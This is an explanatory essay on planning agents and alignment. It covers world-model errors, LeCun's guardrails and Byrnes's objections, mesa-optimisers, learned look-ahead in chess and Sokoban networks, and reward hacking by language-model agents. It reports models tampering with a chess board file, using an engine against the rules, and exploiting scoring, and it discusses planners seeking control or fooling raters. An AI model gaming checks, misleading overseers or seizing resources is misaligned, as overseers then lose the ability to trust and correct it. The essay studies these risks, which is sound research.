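For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber suggest repeatedly running the trained controller in the real game and retraining the model on the new recordings. If the controller uses a trick that works only in the model, the recordings will contradict the model's predictions, and retraining will correct them. The agent has to make the mistake for real first, which is harmless in Doom but could do serious harm elsewhere.

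### Why search finds the errors

Wang and colleagues note that optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. This happens even if the model is as likely to underrate a plan as to overrate it. A plan's predicted score is its true value plus an error, so a planner that picks the highest score selects for overestimation as well as true value.

The damage is greatest where the model has seen little data. Suppose familiar plans are worth 10 and the model's typical error about them is 1, while unfamiliar plans are worth 0 and its typical error is 10. Both errors are independent and normally distributed. The table gives the average predicted score of the top-scoring plan of each sort, with and without a penalty of four times the typical error.

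| Plans of each sort | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Familiar, with penalty | Unfamiliar, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 6 | −40 |
| 1,000 | 13.2 | 32.4 | 9.2 | −7.6 |
| 10 million | 15.3 | 53 | 11.3 | 13 |

A planner that compares one plan of each sort picks the worthless one about 16% of the time. When it compares 1,000 of each, it almost always picks a worthless one. Searching more thoroughly with the same model therefore tends to give a worse result.

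To apply the penalty, the planner needs an estimate of its typical prediction error. Engineers often get one from an ensemble, a group of models trained separately, for example from different random starting points. The models' predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ elsewhere, so their spread indicates how reliable they are. Planning with this kind of penalty is called pessimism. One well-known method, MOPO, subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the predicted reward.

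In the example, pessimism works when the planner searches 1,000 plans, but when it searches 10 million, unfamiliar plans score highest again. A penalty large enough for one amount of search can be too small for a larger one. Ensembles can also miss errors that all their members share. If none of the recordings showed a fireball hitting a player in the corner, five models trained on them might all predict that corners are safe. Ha and Schmidhuber similarly think that models with built-in uncertainty estimates help to some extent but don't fully solve the problem.

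Pessimism also conflicts with learning. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun explains curiosity as trying an action because its result is uncertain and then correcting the model. A curious agent can use the same uncertainty estimate as a pessimistic one, with the sign reversed. Developers can let a system explore in a simulator and make it cautious outside, but a system that has to keep learning in the real world needs some curiosity and some caution there.

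None of this changes the target, so a navigation app with no prediction errors at all would still choose the schoolyard.

### From Doom to robot arms

Later systems use better models and handle longer tasks. PlaNet planned by searching over a compressed state that it learned from images. Its successor, Dreamer, trained a policy on sequences imagined in such a state. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues released in 2023, learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human demonstrations. Dreamer 4, from 2025, sometimes collected diamonds after learning only from recorded play. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

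DreamerV3 simulates only about 15 steps at a time. It can still learn much longer tasks because another network, called a critic, estimates how much reward will follow the last simulated step. If having an iron pickaxe usually leads to a diamond much later, the critic gives a high value to states in which the agent has one. So limiting how many steps a planner looks ahead wouldn't by itself remove its incentive to gather resources.

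LeCun's approach differs mainly in what the model predicts. A video model trained to predict every pixel has to predict details that nothing in the picture determines, such as how each leaf will move. His joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns an abstract representation of the scene and makes its predictions there, leaving out details it can't predict. In the interview he compares this to the gas laws, which predict the pressure of a gas without tracking any molecule. The main technical danger is collapse, in which the network represents every scene identically, making prediction trivial.

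Meta released V-JEPA 2 in 2025 after training it on over a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using the model picked up and moved objects in laboratories that were not in those recordings. The planner received a picture of the desired result and searched for actions whose predicted outcome was closest to that picture in the model's representation. It carried out one action, observed the scene again and re-planned.

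For longer plans, LeCun proposes a hierarchy. In his example of travelling from New York University to Paris, the top level predicts in coarse terms and sets getting to the airport as the target for a lower level, which plans going down to the street and taking a taxi. In 2024 his group was training such a hierarchy on toy problems. AMI Labs, the company he now chairs, has since raised over $1 billion to develop world models, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

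Compressing the world in these ways makes planning practical, but it can also discard information that a safety rule would need. Wang and colleagues point out that two situations may be identical for predicting reward and still differ in ways that affect which action is safe. MuZero, for example, plans with a model that learns only what helps to predict rewards, values and good moves. If a delivery robot used such a model and children in a schoolyard never slowed it down, nothing in training would lead its model to represent them. If an engineer later added a penalty for endangering children, the model's predictions would contain nothing for the penalty to measure. The earlier route planner had this gap only in its target, but the robot would also have it in its world model.

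### The theorem about general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model. Developers therefore can't avoid these problems by training such agents to act well without one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour didn't need a world model, since the world is its own best model.

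Richens and colleagues assume an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The paper assumes nothing about how the agent works or how it was trained.

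The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. The agent must pull the lever 100 times, and its first action commits it to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most 30 times or that it opens more than 30 times. A competent agent will usually commit to the more likely one. Repeating this with other numbers in place of 30 shows where the agent switches, and that number is close to the average number of times the door would open in 100 pulls. Anyone who can give the agent such goals can therefore estimate the probability without ever seeing the door.

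For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, the theorem guarantees

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If p is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, the estimate is within about 0.075 of the true value. With 10,001 steps, it is within 0.0075. But for an event with a probability of one in 1,000, the bound at 101 steps is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. The agent's model could therefore omit the event entirely, even if it is something we would want the model to include, such as a rare explosion.

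Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal at every goal that its next action must achieve, even if nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its behaviour.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents could handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem gives. The environment was much simpler than a city or a laboratory, and the agents could see all of its states. Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about things it can't see.

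The theorem shows that a capable agent's behaviour contains a world model. It doesn't show that the agent plans with that model, although researchers have found signs of planning inside some networks that have no separate planner. In principle, overseers could extract the model and use it to check the agent's plans, and it would be most accurate for the most capable agents. Someone could also extract the model and search it for a path to a target of their own, as they could with the disinterested predictor.

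### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun thinks planners can be much safer than language models. In his design, the planner looks for the actions that minimise a total cost:

total cost = task cost of the final state + guardrail costs of every state on the way

The task cost depends on the task the system is given. The guardrail costs are permanent terms that penalise harm, and neither the system's learning nor anyone outside the system can change them.

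This addresses a weakness of the Outcome Pump, which scored only where the mother ended up and so allowed any path that got her there. A guardrail applies to the whole path, so a plan that injures someone in its third second scores badly even if it ends perfectly. It also covers situations that nobody prepared the system for, since the planner scores every plan afresh. LeCun argues that language models learn good answers to common questions from fine-tuning, but may behave absurdly on the long tail of uncommon ones. He told his audience at Brown that producing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous". If he can get the scoring right, a planner has an advantage in uncommon situations that training on examples can't easily match.

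LeCun also rejects the idea that intelligent machines would naturally want power. He thinks this idea wrongly projects human nature onto machines. Even among people, he argues, intelligence doesn't go with a desire to dominate, and engineers will choose the machines' goals. He expects to get the guardrails right by trial and error in sandboxed systems, and compares the work to writing laws, which societies already do for people and for organisations more capable than any one person. He expects there to be time for this because he thinks cat-level and dog-level AI will come before human-level AI.

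Experiments with language-model agents have tested one part of this, whether predicting consequences makes actions safer. *SafePred* (2026) uses a language model as the world model for an agent that operates a computer, and a guardrail checks the predicted results against a safety policy. This recognised long-term risks better than guardrails that don't look ahead, and its failures came from poor reasoning and gaps in the policy. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that giving predictions more influence over the agent's actions did not steadily improve safety, and that the benefit varied between models and environments. It could also reduce the number of tasks the agent completed, and it required much more computing. These agents lack LeCun's architecture, so the results don't refute him, but they suggest that prediction helps only as far as both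 the forecasts and the written rules are good.

### Writing the costs

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answers that nobody knows how to write those rules. His *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) examines the costs LeCun suggested in a 2022 paper. They include hunger (a low battery), pain, curiosity, and pleasure at human company, praise and joy.

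Hunger alone gives a capable planner a reason to seek control. If people might not recharge it, the planner can lower its expected cost by persuading them to, or by arranging to recharge itself without permission. The same reasoning applies to pain, curiosity and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell. LeCun's point about human nature doesn't rule this out, because the planner needs no desire to dominate anyone.

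The kinder costs are supposed to outweigh such motives, but LeCun's paper describes them in only a few phrases, and Byrnes tries to fill in the detail. People could watch the robot's video and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is with people, whether they are happy, whether they are praising it and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers could train a network to predict these ratings, freeze it and use it as the permanent cost. A planner could then get excellent scores by strapping people into beds and giving them endless heroin, so that they deliriously thanked it. It might also find that films of happy people lower its cost, and that certain odd textures in those films lower it even more.

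These errors are like the ones Ha and Schmidhuber's controller exploited, except that they are in the cost function instead of the world model. LeCun's design also has a trainable critic that estimates a plan's future costs, and it can have such errors too. Freezing the ratings network protects it from tampering but also prevents anyone from repairing it. As the world model and the search improve, they will reach stranger futures, but the frozen ratings network will not improve with them.

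LeCun's slides, from a year after Byrnes's post, list several problems still to solve, including learning cost functions from observed behaviour and preventing bad plans in parts of the world where the model is uncertain. Both men agree that much of this is unsolved, but LeCun treats it as engineering that will proceed alongside the rest. Byrnes compares the project to breeding a new intelligent species, and thinks researchers should stop everything else until they know how to make it care about people. He also doubts that testing would catch the problem in time, because an AI able to invent new technology has options unlike anything in its earlier experience.

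Byrnes believes a solution is possible, since human brains have motives that produce kindness. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to LeCun's architecture that might meet his objections. It also describes the exercise as useful for people who doubt the architecture will work, as practice in finding flaws in alignment proposals that AI systems write.

### Ruthless by default

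In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, Byrnes extended the argument from LeCun's design to planners and reinforcement learners in general. An AI that could found and run innovative companies for years would choose actions that almost never arise by chance, so its ability to find them needs an explanation. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice: imitation, in which the AI predicts what a skilled person would do and does that, and consequentialism, in which it searches for whatever actions bring about the future it is aiming for.

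Byrnes accepts that the language models of early 2026 were not ruthless, because an AI that imitates people picks up some of their restraint. A consequentialist AI, which lacks this source of restraint, turns "it's good if the human is happy" into maximising the probability that the human is happy, which might mean drugging them, and "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes points to people who built such systems in the 2010s and saw them exploit every loophole in a score. He doesn't object to ruthless optimisation in chess or chip design. But he argues that imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people have already worked out, so developers who want superintelligence will end up using consequentialism.

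If developers find a way to take language models far beyond human knowledge, Byrnes expects it to involve consequentialist training, which would make the models ruthless too. One reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* objected that reinforcement learning already made up a growing share of language models' training, and that it might produce consequentialists with human-like goals because the models start by imitating humans. Another thought it more than 50% likely that developers could train a decent character into a model and preserve it through later training.

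Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of AIs are sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and must keep inventing new fields of science, as humanity did. They would have to decide which of their new ideas to learn from, and errors would accumulate unless they had some objective for separating good ideas from bad. Over time, what they learned from that objective would dilute what they had learned from people. If each round of learning replaced a tenth of what they had learned before, only about 12% would still come from human data after 20 rounds.

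Byrnes's argument also depends on how a planner finds its candidate plans. The charging robot started from random plans, but a planner can also start from the suggestions of a network that imitates people. A modest search among those would behave more like a quantiliser than a maximiser, and the argument would have much less force. That protection could disappear if the network learned from the planner's own searches instead. AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, searches only among moves that a network suggests, but the network learned from the program's own earlier searches, without any human games.

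However, an AI's character needn't weaken as the data is diluted. Another reader pointed out that people who get better at pursuing a goal still notice when the results conflict with their deeper values, which limits what they learn from success. An AI with a decent character might select what it learns in the same way. With his sealed box, Byrnes assumes that the objective alone determines what the AI learns, and this is the part of his argument that most needs evidence.

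## Search that training may build inside a neural network

In LeCun's design, engineers write the planner's search and choose what it minimises. Training could also produce a search that nobody wrote. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters until its outputs score well, without specifying how it should produce them. If comparing predicted consequences helps the network score well, it may learn to do that. Its target would then be encoded in millions of parameters instead of written in code.

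*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a trained network a mesa-optimiser if it runs a search of its own. The training process, which searches for a good network, is the base optimiser, and "mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta". Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a network is a mesa-optimiser. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer did any searching. Similarly, a network could excel at its task by applying good rules learned in training, without searching.

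### When learned search would pay

Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to show when training would favour search over habits. An environment contains N situations, each of which needs its own policy, and training has P bits of optimisation power to spend. A network that can do x bits of searching for itself costs f(x) bits to train. Training then favours the x that gives the highest value of

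(P − f(x)) / N + x

The first term represents the tuning of habits, which training has to spread over every situation. The second represents the search, which can be applied entirely to the situation at hand. Suppose the budget is 10,000 bits, and a search that supplies 20 bits uses 5,000 of them.

| Situations | Bits per situation, habits only | Bits per situation, habits and search |
|---|---|---|
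| 10 | 1,000 | 520 |
| 250 | 40 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 25 |

In Hubinger and colleagues' model, training produces habits in a narrow environment and search in a varied one. They acknowledge that the model rests on questionable simplifications, but they list other reasons to expect learned search. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a program that can solve any maze may be shorter than a list of the turns in one long maze. Memory also makes learned search more likely, because the network can carry intermediate results from one step to the next. Learning to predict people may teach a network to plan, since people plan.

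Other conditions make learned search less likely. A penalty on running time favours ready-made rules over search, and including a hand-written search algorithm reduces the benefit of learning another. Training also improves a network through small changes, so it may never produce a search algorithm if a partly formed one is useless.

### Two ways for the target to go wrong

If training does produce a mesa-optimiser, its target can differ from what the designers want for two reasons. The training objective may not match their intentions, which Hubinger and colleagues call the outer alignment problem. A delivery robot whose reward depends only on delivery time has this problem. The network may also learn a different objective from the one used to train it, which is the inner alignment problem, so correcting the reward is not enough.

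In one of their examples, an agent learns to find the door in a maze, and every door it meets in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things get the same reward in training. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second agent finds its way as well as before, but it goes to the red objects instead of a door.

More informative training data would not always help. Suppose that pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward arrives with the light. The timing shows that the reward depends on the light, not the button press. But training selects agents by their behaviour, and an agent that wants to press the button behaves exactly like one that wants the light, so training cannot favour one over the other.

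A substitute objective can be an advantage because it saves computation. A child who cared only about spreading their genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers their chance of reproducing twenty years later. Pain gives a child an immediate reason to avoid stubbing a toe. Evolution therefore produced people who care about food, company and comfort, and who may decide not to have children.

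Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a model that understands the training objective and satisfies it only as a means to some other end. Such a model would look well behaved throughout training.

### Looking ahead in chess

In 2019, researchers had little evidence about whether any ordinary network had learned to search. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, was a useful test case because its network can play well without the hand-written tree search it normally uses. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. It has 15 layers and computes a separate set of activations (intermediate numbers) for each of the 64 squares.

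The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't, so that simple rules of thumb were less likely to be enough to solve them. For each puzzle, they also made a slightly altered board, for example by removing a piece, that changed the network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker version. They then ran the network on the original board, replacing its activations for a single square with those from the altered board.

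The square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, mattered far more than most. Copying that square's activations at the tenth layer had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The equivalent fall was from 50% to about 37% for the most influential of the squares with no special role in the puzzle.

Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the second move's square back to the first's. When they set one of its numbers to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind in the network, the damage in more than a tenth of the puzzles was at least as great as a fall from 50% to 18% in the probability given to the correct move. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations, to predict where the second move would land. It was right 92% of the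 time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random parameters.

The probe shows only that information about the future move is present, while the other two experiments show that the network uses it. None of them shows that the network compares several lines of play, as a search would have to. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found some evidence that it does. In 609 puzzles with two first moves that were about equally good, disrupting the later part of one line often made the network more likely to start the other. Cruz also traced look-ahead as far as the player's fourth move, though the signal was weak by then, and couldn't determine whether this was real planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

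Leela is also an unusually favourable case for finding search inside a network, because its developers trained it to match the output of an earlier model's tree search. It may have learned a compressed version of a search algorithm that people wrote.

The look-ahead does not always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would play if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, it had the right move at some intermediate layer but later replaced it. The signs of look-ahead were still there. In 97% of these puzzles, the network rated the position after the right move as more likely to win than the position after the move it chose.

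The difference seems to arise because the network's last layers increasingly favour safe play, while about 87% of the puzzles required a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to weaken that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. So a network can contain something like a search that doesn't determine its output.

### A planner that nobody wrote

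Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from reward alone, with no built-in world model and no search to copy. To call it a planner, they required it to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

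Bush and colleagues used probes on the activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent built the routes from both ends at once, and sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, its plans improved.

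The researchers then edited the plans. In 200 levels with a short and a long route, they altered the activations to represent a plan to take the long route. At the last layer, this worked 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random alterations of similar size. Similar edits made the agent push a box along a longer route 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random alterations. This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because the agent carried out the plan that the researchers had written into it.

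In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. Parts of its memory each represent a direction of movement, and together they hold the planned path. Learned weights extend the path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle causes a negative signal to travel back along the path, erasing it and letting an alternative take over. Where two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. Wiping the memory that held the paths lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the rest lowered it by 10.5%.

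Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimisers that act in an environment exist. They also found a small inner misalignment. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but nothing in the stored paths represents their length. The network usually takes the shorter path only because it finishes building that one first. The researchers exploited this to make it choose the longer of two paths.

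It is less certain that the network meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because they require an explicitly represented objective and this network's preferences are spread across its path signals and the speed at which those signals grow. Its world model also covers only walls, boxes and targets on a grid, so it can't consider plans involving anything outside the game. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general agent would learn to plan in a general environment.

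### Planning a rhyme

Language models have a much wider world to plan in, but the evidence that they plan internally is weaker. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that predictable outputs don't show planning, since a probe could predict the future outputs of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which takes no planning. They say a model plans only if something inside it represents a later word, causes the model to produce that word, and shapes the words before it so that it fits. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly separates information that a probe can detect from information that affects the output.

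The best-known positive result comes from Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who in 2025 studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. Hanna and Ameisen describe one that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and a representation of "rabbit" was already affecting the line before Claude reached that word. When the researchers altered that representation, the final word and the words leading up to it changed.

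Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in open models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest test, a model had to give the next word after a phrase such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an" because the word after it is "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest was right on more than 80% of the examples that needed "an". Suppressing the largest model's representation of the coming noun made it worse at these examples, and strengthening that representation in models that had failed made them much better.

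Couplets were harder, and the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme sound the model had stored at the end of the first line, it produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so it was carrying the sound forward. The rest of the second line also changed, but the new wording didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach, so the model seems to have started the line with little planning for how it would end. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the small model Gemma-2-2B improvised on a rhyming task of the kind that Claude had completed by planning ahead.

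Planning in Qwen-3 increased with size, and the leading models of 2026 are far larger, so these results can't show how far ahead such models plan. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that reinforcement learning adds pressure to plan, because a model that learns from its own outputs has to continue the sentences it starts, even when it has prepared them badly. Still, choosing "an" to fit the next word is very far from searching through possible futures of the world.

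### Aiming at a rating

If training produces a powerful search, the danger will depend on how the system uses it. Alex Turner, whose theorems about power-seeking were discussed with AIXI, thinks many alignment proposals start from a bad design. In some, one part of an AI proposes plans and another part rates them. In others, the AI takes the highest-rated of all possible plans. Either way, the AI searches for a high rating, and if it can consider enough plans, the highest-rated one will be one that fools the rater. Turner thinks this would happen even if the goal were only to make diamonds, so he doesn't attribute the problem to the complexity of human values.

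He compares two schoolboys. One wants his mother to judge that he is working hard, and the other wants to work hard. They behave alike at first, but as the first boy gets cleverer, he has more reason to study what sways his mother's judgement. The second boy has no reason to fool her or himself, because a plan that relies on a trick involves no hard work.

This picture is part of shard theory, which Turner helped to develop. The theory holds that training gives an agent many separate motives, or shards, each of which becomes active in certain situations. Active shards make the agent more or less likely to choose the plans it happens to consider, and the agent never ranks every possible plan by a single score. Leela's mistakes on puzzles look a little like this, in that learned caution outweighs the line of moves that look-ahead found.

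Turner makes a good case against building an AI to seek high ratings, but his alternative protects less if the agent considers very many plans. Even an agent that isn't trying to fool anyone will tend to pick plans that its own values overrate, for the same reason that a planner with an imperfect world model picks plans the model overrates. Turner accepts that this is a matter of degree. He expects only small errors when someone chooses between a few ordinary options, and he doesn't promise that training will produce good motives.

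### How many goals fit the data

Hubinger and colleagues argue that if the training data can't distinguish between many objectives, most of the mesa-optimisers that do well in training will have a wrong objective, because only one of those objectives is right.

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject arguments that count possible goals in this way. Like the ranking of all possible cancer cures, such a count means little without a base distribution, which here is how likely training is to find each goal. Suppose 1,000 goals fit the data and only one is right. The right goal has a 0.1% chance if training is equally likely to find any of them, but about a 67% chance if training is 2,000 times more likely to find it than any particular wrong one. Countless functions also fit the training data but fail on new data, yet networks do well on new data far more often than a simple count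 of functions would suggest.

So the dispute is about which goals training finds easily. Hubinger and colleagues expect that some wrong objectives will usually be simpler than the right one, and so easier to find. They point out that evolution could not easily have made early humans care about their genes, since early humans could not learn from experience that genes existed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that language models do learn what "helpful" and "honest" mean, from human writing early in training, before developers shape their behaviour. He thinks that having the concept of honesty so early makes it more likely to become part of a model's motives, though a model can understand honesty without valuing it.

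### Refusing, or wanting the right future

Carlsmith was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares which argues that training will give AIs strange motives that lead to catastrophe once the AIs are powerful. He agrees that the motives may well be strange. He also accepts that if an AI optimised extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term goals, the resulting world would be nearly worthless to people.

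But he doesn't think developers should build AIs with such goals. He wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse to take actions such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. Their safety would come from an aversion to those actions, whatever they think of the long-term results. This leaves more room for error, because an AI's reasons for refusing could be odd as long as it refuses whenever it matters. Similarly, an image classifier can be reliable enough to use even though it makes some mistakes that no person would.

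Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI with some long-term goals as well as scruples might find a harmful action that its scruples don't cover, a problem called the nearest unblocked strategy. Developers would also have to get the refusals right the first time an AI has a real opportunity to seize power. He calls relying on such AIs extremely dangerous, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

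### Does hard research need outcome-directed systems?

A 2024 report, *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, argues that the most useful AIs would have to be directed at outcomes. It considers research on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. Nobody can list the steps of such research in advance, so people have to describe the task by its result. The obstacles are too varied and unfamiliar for an AI to have memorised an answer to each, so it must work out new strategies as it goes, and a strategy is good if it still leads to the result.

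The report defines an outcome goal by what it ignores:

P(success | final state, actions) = P(success | final state)

If a target specifies only how things should end, the way the AI gets there doesn't affect whether it succeeds. The Outcome Pump's user set a target of this kind.

An AI with such a goal could still observe limits on its actions, and the report says that it need not pursue the goal by any means necessary. But it is hard to find limits that a creative search can't get around. A rule against false statements leaves the AI free to mislead people with carefully chosen truths. A better rule would forbid it from leaving people with less accurate beliefs, but that rule limits outcomes rather than actions.

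Training may also produce something that only looks like a limit. Suppose an AI learns to solve puzzles, and its trainers give it a low reward whenever it hacks the program that checks its answers. It might come to reject hacking, or it might come to believe, wrongly, that hacking doesn't work. Either would stop the hacking during training. But an AI doing original research has to keep correcting its beliefs, and if only that false belief kept it from hacking, it may start once it corrects the belief.

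The report's examples of large scientific projects include the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude is evidence that research this hard does not always require a dangerous system. It is weaker evidence about an AI that directs its own learning for years. The report expects large scientific projects to need such an AI, because waiting for people to choose each lesson would slow the work to human speed.

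Carlsmith could accept most of this. An AI that follows an instruction to cure a disease will choose many of its actions for their results, and he objects only to long-term goals that go beyond the instruction. He disagrees with the report about whether learned refusals will hold while the same system searches hard for a way to finish its task. Turner's example of the schoolboys suggests that they might hold if the AI cares about what the refusals protect and doesn't treat them as obstacles. The report predicts that a strong search will find gaps in the refusals anyway.

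No experiment has yet tested this in a system capable of such research. In Leela, a learned habit can override a plan found by look-ahead, which is what Carlsmith needs refusals to do. But Leela's caution was a mistake by the standard of its own training, which would have put almost all the weight on the winning move. Better training should therefore remove it. Training would also tend to remove a refusal that makes an AI fail at its task, unless its developers also reward the refusal.

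## Language-model agents that reach goals by unintended routes

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game. It never finished the race because it could score more by circling a lagoon and hitting the same three targets whenever they reappeared. It outscored human players by 20% on average, even though it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way.

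That agent found its trick by trial and error in a single game. A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, issuing commands to a computer and reading the results. It can find an unintended route on a task it has never seen. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rewrote a classic set of safety tests for reinforcement learners as text. Without training on the tests, language models got high scores while doing badly on safety goals that the score didn't measure. Some of the behaviour that looked safe seemed to come from misunderstanding the task.

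### Chess against an unbeatable engine

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, told language models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than they are. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports the figures from the August 2025 version of the study, which replaced those in earlier press coverage. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88% of runs and never won by playing chess. In one case it edited the file that stored the board. The older o1-preview attempted something similar in 36% of 123 runs.

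The task had no ordinary path to success, like the strictest wishes for the Outcome Pump. The 88% therefore shows what o3 did when it couldn't succeed by playing fairly, and is weak evidence of how often it cheats on tasks it can do. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, has figures for a wider range of tasks. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that o3 exploited the scoring in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set. METR suggests the difference may arise because the model could see the whole scoring function in the second set, which made it easier to bypass.

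The wording of the prompt mattered too. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tampered with the board only when Palisade used a prompt that talked up the opponent. The released o1 and o3-mini never tried to tamper, but they failed to operate the test environment unusually often, so they may have declined to cheat or never got far enough to do it. Palisade's judges disagreed on up to a quarter of the runs, and all the results come from one task. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) tested seven open models in 175 configurations of several other tests, and warns that a rate of out-of-bounds behaviour means little apart from the condition that produced it.

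### What counts as "your ability"

Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, showed that a few words in a prompt can matter a great deal. The paper describes a November repeat of another researcher's chess test, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The prompt stated that the test measured the model's "ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. Astra used the Stockfish engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final reports.

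The prompt did not forbid the engine. Hoang wondered whether a model that OpenAI had trained to use tools could reasonably take "your ability" to include the available tools. He added a file defining "your own ability" as what the model could work out with its own knowledge and reasoning. The file didn't mention engines either. Astra read it at the start of each of five games, never used the engine and lost all five. Hoang then tried 41 shorter wordings and tested the five most promising in ten new games each.

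| Wording | Games in which Astra used the engine |
|---|---|
| Original: "your ability" | 20 of 20 |
| Full definition in a linked file | 0 of 5 |
| Three very short definitions that mention reasoning | 0 of 30 |
| "Your own reasoning" in the prompt, with no file | 1 of 10 |
| Linked file that reads only "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

Five games without the engine are too few to establish a rate, since that result would be unsurprising even if Astra used the engine in a third of games. The 30 games with short definitions suggest that the true rate with such wordings is below about 10%.

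A search for any path to a win would have kept using the engine. The definition didn't change the scoring: a win was still worth 1 and a loss 0, so Astra gave up an almost certain point in every game. The Outcome Pump could never do this, because a file explaining what the user meant would have no effect on its future function. Astra's choice of path clearly depended on how it interpreted the task as well as on the score. Hoang concludes that the original result is weak evidence of a model knowingly breaking a rule, and that testers should distinguish this from failing to infer an unstated rule.

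Misreading may not be the whole explanation. As Hoang accepts, a test of chess ability reasonably implies that the player chooses the moves. Astra took the other reading all 20 times, and that reading led to a win. Training may have produced a model that obeys clear rules but interprets unclear ones in whichever way raises its score. An experimenter could test this with an equally vague instruction for which the permissive reading lowers the score. If the model then switched to the strict reading, the score would be influencing its interpretation.

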